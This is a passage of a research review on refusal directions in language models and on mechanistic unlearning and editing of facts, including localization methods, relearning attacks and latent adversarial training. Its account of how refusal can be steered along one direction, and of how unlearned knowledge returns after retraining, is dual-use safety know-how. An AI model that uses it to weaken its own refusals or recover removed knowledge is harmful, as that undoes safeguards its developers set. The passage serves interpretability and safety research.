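The causal finding has held up well for refusals of harmful requests. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested whether one, two, three or five directions were needed to control refusal reliably in a Qwen model and a Llama model. One was enough for safety refusals, and more added little. But three ways of computing the direction produced different directions that worked about equally well. "Single" is therefore right only in the sense that one direction is sufficient, since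 more than one exists.

But when they told the models to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion, even five directions didn't reliably control these refusals. Using three or more also began to make Qwen's replies incoherent, so the Llama results are the clearer evidence.

Researchers still use the one-direction version because it is simple and works. Some steering vectors weaken refusal as a side effect, and *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) corrects them by removing their overlap with the refusal direction. Treating refusal as one direction preserved the vectors' intended effects better than treating it as four or eight. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) also builds its reference direction as the 2024 paper did, but sorts prompts by whether the model refused them, which avoids some of the earlier confusion between harm and refusal.

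It is less clear why a single direction is enough. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, links it to repetitive openings such as "I'm sorry" in the training data. The evidence comes from one model with a billion weights. If the finding holds for other models, the refusal direction is partly a product of how developers currently train models to refuse, and different training could make refusal less dependent on it. The direction affects whether a model answers but not what it knows, and Syed's later work on unlearning addresses that knowledge.

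## Unlearning facts by changing where they are looked up

A developer might want a language model to forget that Tim Duncan plays basketball. Fine-tuning can quickly stop the model from completing "Tim Duncan plays the sport of" with "basketball", but this may only hide the answer. If the model still picks basketball from a list of sports, or gets the answer right again after brief retraining on other athletes, the knowledge is still in its weights.

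In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo and colleagues tested whether this depends on which weights the developer changes. Guo and Syed contributed equally to the paper, which the team worked on partly during MATS and presented at an ICML 2024 workshop and then at ICML 2025. It covers both unlearning, which removes a piece of knowledge, and editing, which replaces it with a new answer, though most of the experiments are edits.

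### Lookup and extraction

Many people are named "Tim" or "Duncan", so a language model has to combine the two names before it can recall anything about the athlete Tim Duncan. In December 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda, Syed's mentor, described how the language model Pythia 2.8B does this for about 1,500 athletes. The first two layers (0 and 1) gather the parts of the name at its last token. In the lookup stage, MLP layers 2 to 6 add information about the person at that token, including the sport. In the extraction stage, attention heads in later layers fetch the sport from the name to the end of the prompt and raise the score of the correct word.

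To check this account, the team reduced the prompt to the athlete's name and replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onward with their averages. A simple classifier could still identify the correct sport from the activations after layer 6 for 85% of athletes. The model therefore looks up the sport while processing the name, with little use of attention and regardless of the question that follows.

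Extraction depends more on the prompt. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found several kinds of attention head whose contributions add up. Some attend mainly to the name and extract facts about the person, even facts the prompt doesn't ask for. Others attend mainly to words such as "plays the sport of", and some do both. An edit that blocks extraction for one wording may therefore fail when someone rephrases the question. For example, a multiple-choice question calls for a different form of answer, and other heads may produce it using the information about the sport that is still present at the name.

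However, the two stages are not completely separate. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) also found that early-to-middle layers add information about the subject to the representation of its name, and that attention then does most of the extraction. But it found that the attention weights often store the link between a subject and its attribute. Changing only the lookup layers could leave that part of a fact in place.

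### Finding the lookup layers

Localization means choosing which components an edit may change. Guo and colleagues use the term "output tracing" for methods that choose components only by their effect on the model's final output. They tested both causal tracing and attribution patching. The latter is the gradient-based estimate that EAP also uses.

Causal tracing adds random noise to the subject's embeddings, so that the model loses the answer, then restores some of the original activations:

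tracing effect = p(answer | noisy subject, activation restored) − p(answer | noisy subject)

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to the subject lowers that probability to 0.001. If restoring one activation then raised it to 0.401, the effect would be the increase, 0.4.

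Guo and colleagues suspected that output tracing would favor extraction components, because many facts share them and they act directly on the output. Their alternative, fact lookup localization, selects the MLP layers that add facts about the subject to the residual stream. They found these layers in two ways.

For the athletes, the team trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the sport from the model's activations after each layer. They selected the layers over which accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They also found attention heads after layer 2 that affected how the models represented the sport, but left them out because heads can have many other roles.

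The second dataset, CounterFact, contains varied facts, such as which country Paris is in. Its answers don't fall into a few categories that a probe could learn, so the team used path patching, which is activation patching along a single route from one component to another. They first found the extraction components by patching the direct routes from heads and MLPs to the output. They then patched the routes from each MLP to those components and kept the MLPs that changed the logit difference by more than 0.02. Path patching still measures effects on the output, but only those that pass through the extraction components, so the contrast with output tracing is less sharp for CounterFact than for the athletes.

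### How the edits worked

After choosing the components, the team fine-tuned only those, using a loss with three terms:

L = λ₁ · L_new + λ₂ · L_retain + λ₃ · L_text

Each term is a cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired token. L_new is computed on the new, false answers, L_retain on the correct answers to the facts the model should keep, and L_text on ordinary text. The λs weight the terms. If the new answer for Tim Duncan is "baseball" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, L_new is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1. For unlearning without a new answer, the team replaced L_new with a term based on log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct sport.

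They edited the same three models, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The sports data covered 1,567 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. In the main task, they chose 16 or 64 athletes at random and reassigned each to one of the other two sports. In another, they reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf. They also edited 16 or 64 facts from CounterFact, and in a separate test they edited 64 in four rounds of 16.

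Unlearning could change the same number of weights whether the components were chosen by output tracing, by fact lookup or at random. The other baselines were random MLPs, all the MLPs, and the whole model without localization.

### Results for individual athletes

Every localization did almost perfectly on the wording used in training, so the other tests matter more. When the team gave the models four sports to choose from, models edited in the lookup layers chose the new sport more often than those edited elsewhere, by more than 40 percentage points.

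In the relearning test, the team retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport reveals almost nothing about another's, so if the model recovers the untrained answers, the edit probably hadn't removed them. Up to 63% of the forgotten information came back after edits based on causal tracing, and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time. But editing the whole model, editing all the MLPs and both random baselines were competitive with fact lookup on this test, so the result is better evidence against output tracing than for fact lookup in particular.

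The team also checked whether the edited models still held the old answers, by training new probes on athletes whose sport they hadn't changed and applying them to the athletes whose sport they had. After edits guided by output tracing, probes in the early layers still detected the original sport almost 100% of the time. They detected it least often after fact lookup edits, and the new sport appeared earlier and more consistently. In Gemma-2-9B, though, editing the whole model, all the MLPs or random MLPs worked about as well as fact lookup edits.

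Part of the contrast in early layers is inevitable, since changing a late layer can't affect activations that the model computes before it. The leftover knowledge still matters, because any later component can use it.

Another experiment shows the difference between hiding a fact and removing it most clearly. Guo and colleagues trained models to unlearn the sport of every basketball player, then measured how often the models still answered correctly. They also tested the models on MMLU, a broad exam, to check for general damage.

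| Components changed | Original wording (lower is better) | Multiple choice (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

With attribution patching, the model never gave the right answer to the original wording but chose it in more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions. Fact lookup did best, but changing the whole model came fairly close, and both were below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. Changing the whole model therefore gave most of the advantage over output tracing without any localization, though with a slightly lower MMLU score.

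Attribution patching, which EAP relies on, was among the weaker methods in this paper for choosing what to edit. For a set of 16 CounterFact facts, it selected 60% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and only 9% of those in the lookup layers. This doesn't contradict the circuit results, because attribution patching identifies components that affect the output, and those may not be the best ones to edit. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the team reused causal tracing's learning rates for attribution patching and for random components, even though they found that the best rate depended heavily on the localization.

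### Weaker results

When the team edited models to identify all of a sport's athletes as golfers, most localizations performed about equally, with fact lookup slightly ahead on multiple choice. The relearning test was informative only for edits to individual athletes. After whole-sport edits, every model regained 100% accuracy, but a model that relearns "basketball" for half the players can reasonably give the same answer for the rest. On CounterFact, no model regained more than 7%.

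Editing the fact lookup components did work best on CounterFact's multiple-choice questions. It also worked best on paraphrased prompts, except that editing random components worked better when the edits were made in rounds.

The evidence that output tracing fails is stronger than the evidence for why. To see which weights each localization relies on, the team trained masks that set about 6 million weights to zero. They concluded that output tracing and unlocalized editing change extraction more than lookup. But the causal tracing mask removed 0.15% of the weights in the extraction MLPs, 0.13% in the lookup layers and 0.11% in the extraction heads. These differences are too small to support much of an explanation.

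### The objection from Hase and colleagues

The main argument against using localization for editing predates the paper. Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could recall. They then edited each fact at various layers with ROME, which rewrites one MLP matrix. If localization helps, edits should work best at the layers where tracing locates the fact.

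They found no such relationship. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Even in a version of the task designed to match causal tracing as closely as possible, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

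Guo and colleagues accept this for causal tracing, and their own results support it, but they argue that usefulness depends on the kind of localization. The two papers also emphasize different measures of success. Hase and colleagues mainly measured the new answer's probability on the original prompt, where ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. Guo and colleagues also found little difference on the original wording, and they base their argument on results from rephrased questions and retraining.

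For the athletes, fact lookup localization always selected a block of early MLPs, which is close to the early-to-middle rule that Hase and colleagues found to work without tracing. Guo and colleagues compared this localization with choosing random MLPs and with choosing all of them, but not with choosing an early block without probes. It is therefore hard to tell how much the interpretability improved on simply editing early MLPs.

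### Later evidence on localized unlearning

To control where facts were stored, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught two models facts about fictional authors by updating a random 10% of the vectors that store information in the MLPs. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either those vectors or a different random 10%. With four unlearning methods, changing the correct vectors gave no significant advantage in balancing forgetting against retention. This seriously challenges the idea that a fact must be removed from where it is stored, but they didn't test whether the facts would return after retraining.

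Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) did test this in *LACUNA*. They planted personal details of invented people in known weights, then checked whether unlearning methods changed those weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best existing method scored 0.515 for email addresses, and a method given the true location scored 0.915. After retraining on other people's details, models unlearned with this method leaked the fewest email addresses, while those unlearned with two existing methods that localize first leaked many. For numerical details, the method resisted retraining no better than the best existing one. It also used a different training objective from the others, so location may not explain the whole difference.

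Together, these results suggest that the right location matters more for whether forgetting lasts than for how well it works at first. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) offers some support. It proposes to predict resistance to retraining from how much an update concentrates on weights critical to the forgotten data and avoids those critical to the rest, rather than from the update's total size, which can be misleading.

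How well unlearning works also depends on the fact being removed. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* that examples that are easy to unlearn rely on short pathways in early-to-middle layers, while harder ones rely on longer pathways closer to the output. If this holds for facts like the athletes' sports, a method that changes only early layers may work best on the facts that were already easiest to remove.

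Most unlearning still doesn't last. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports the conclusion that existing methods mainly hide knowledge rather than remove it. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025), Hong, Yu and colleagues argue that evaluations should therefore inspect a model's parameters as well as its answers.

### Approaches that don't depend on finding the fact

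In latent adversarial training, an optimizer searches for small changes to the residual stream that bring out an unwanted behavior, and the model is then trained to behave well despite them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, added this to existing methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge. Retraining on two examples then closed an average of 59.9% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original, compared with 74.7% without latent adversarial training. Syed is not one of the paper's eleven authors, but they thank him in the acknowledgments for useful conversations.

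Other work emphasizes side effects more than location. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) found in 50 unlearning runs that retraining could usually reverse only the forgetting that occurred after general performance began to decline. As little as 0.1% disruption could make the unlearning fragile. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) combined CIR with a method that targets minor components of a model's representations, and the combination resisted retraining better than either method alone.

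Developers could also train models in ways that make knowledge easier to remove later. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites Guo and Syed's paper among the controlled tests of localization and examines how much shared structure between different kinds of knowledge affects unlearning. The researchers trained six small models that separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. For the same amount of forgetting, the models with the most separation had about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge under two of three unlearning methods, but the third method showed only a small benefit. Boglioni and colleagues likewise suggest that developers who train on sensitive data confine it to particular weights from the start.
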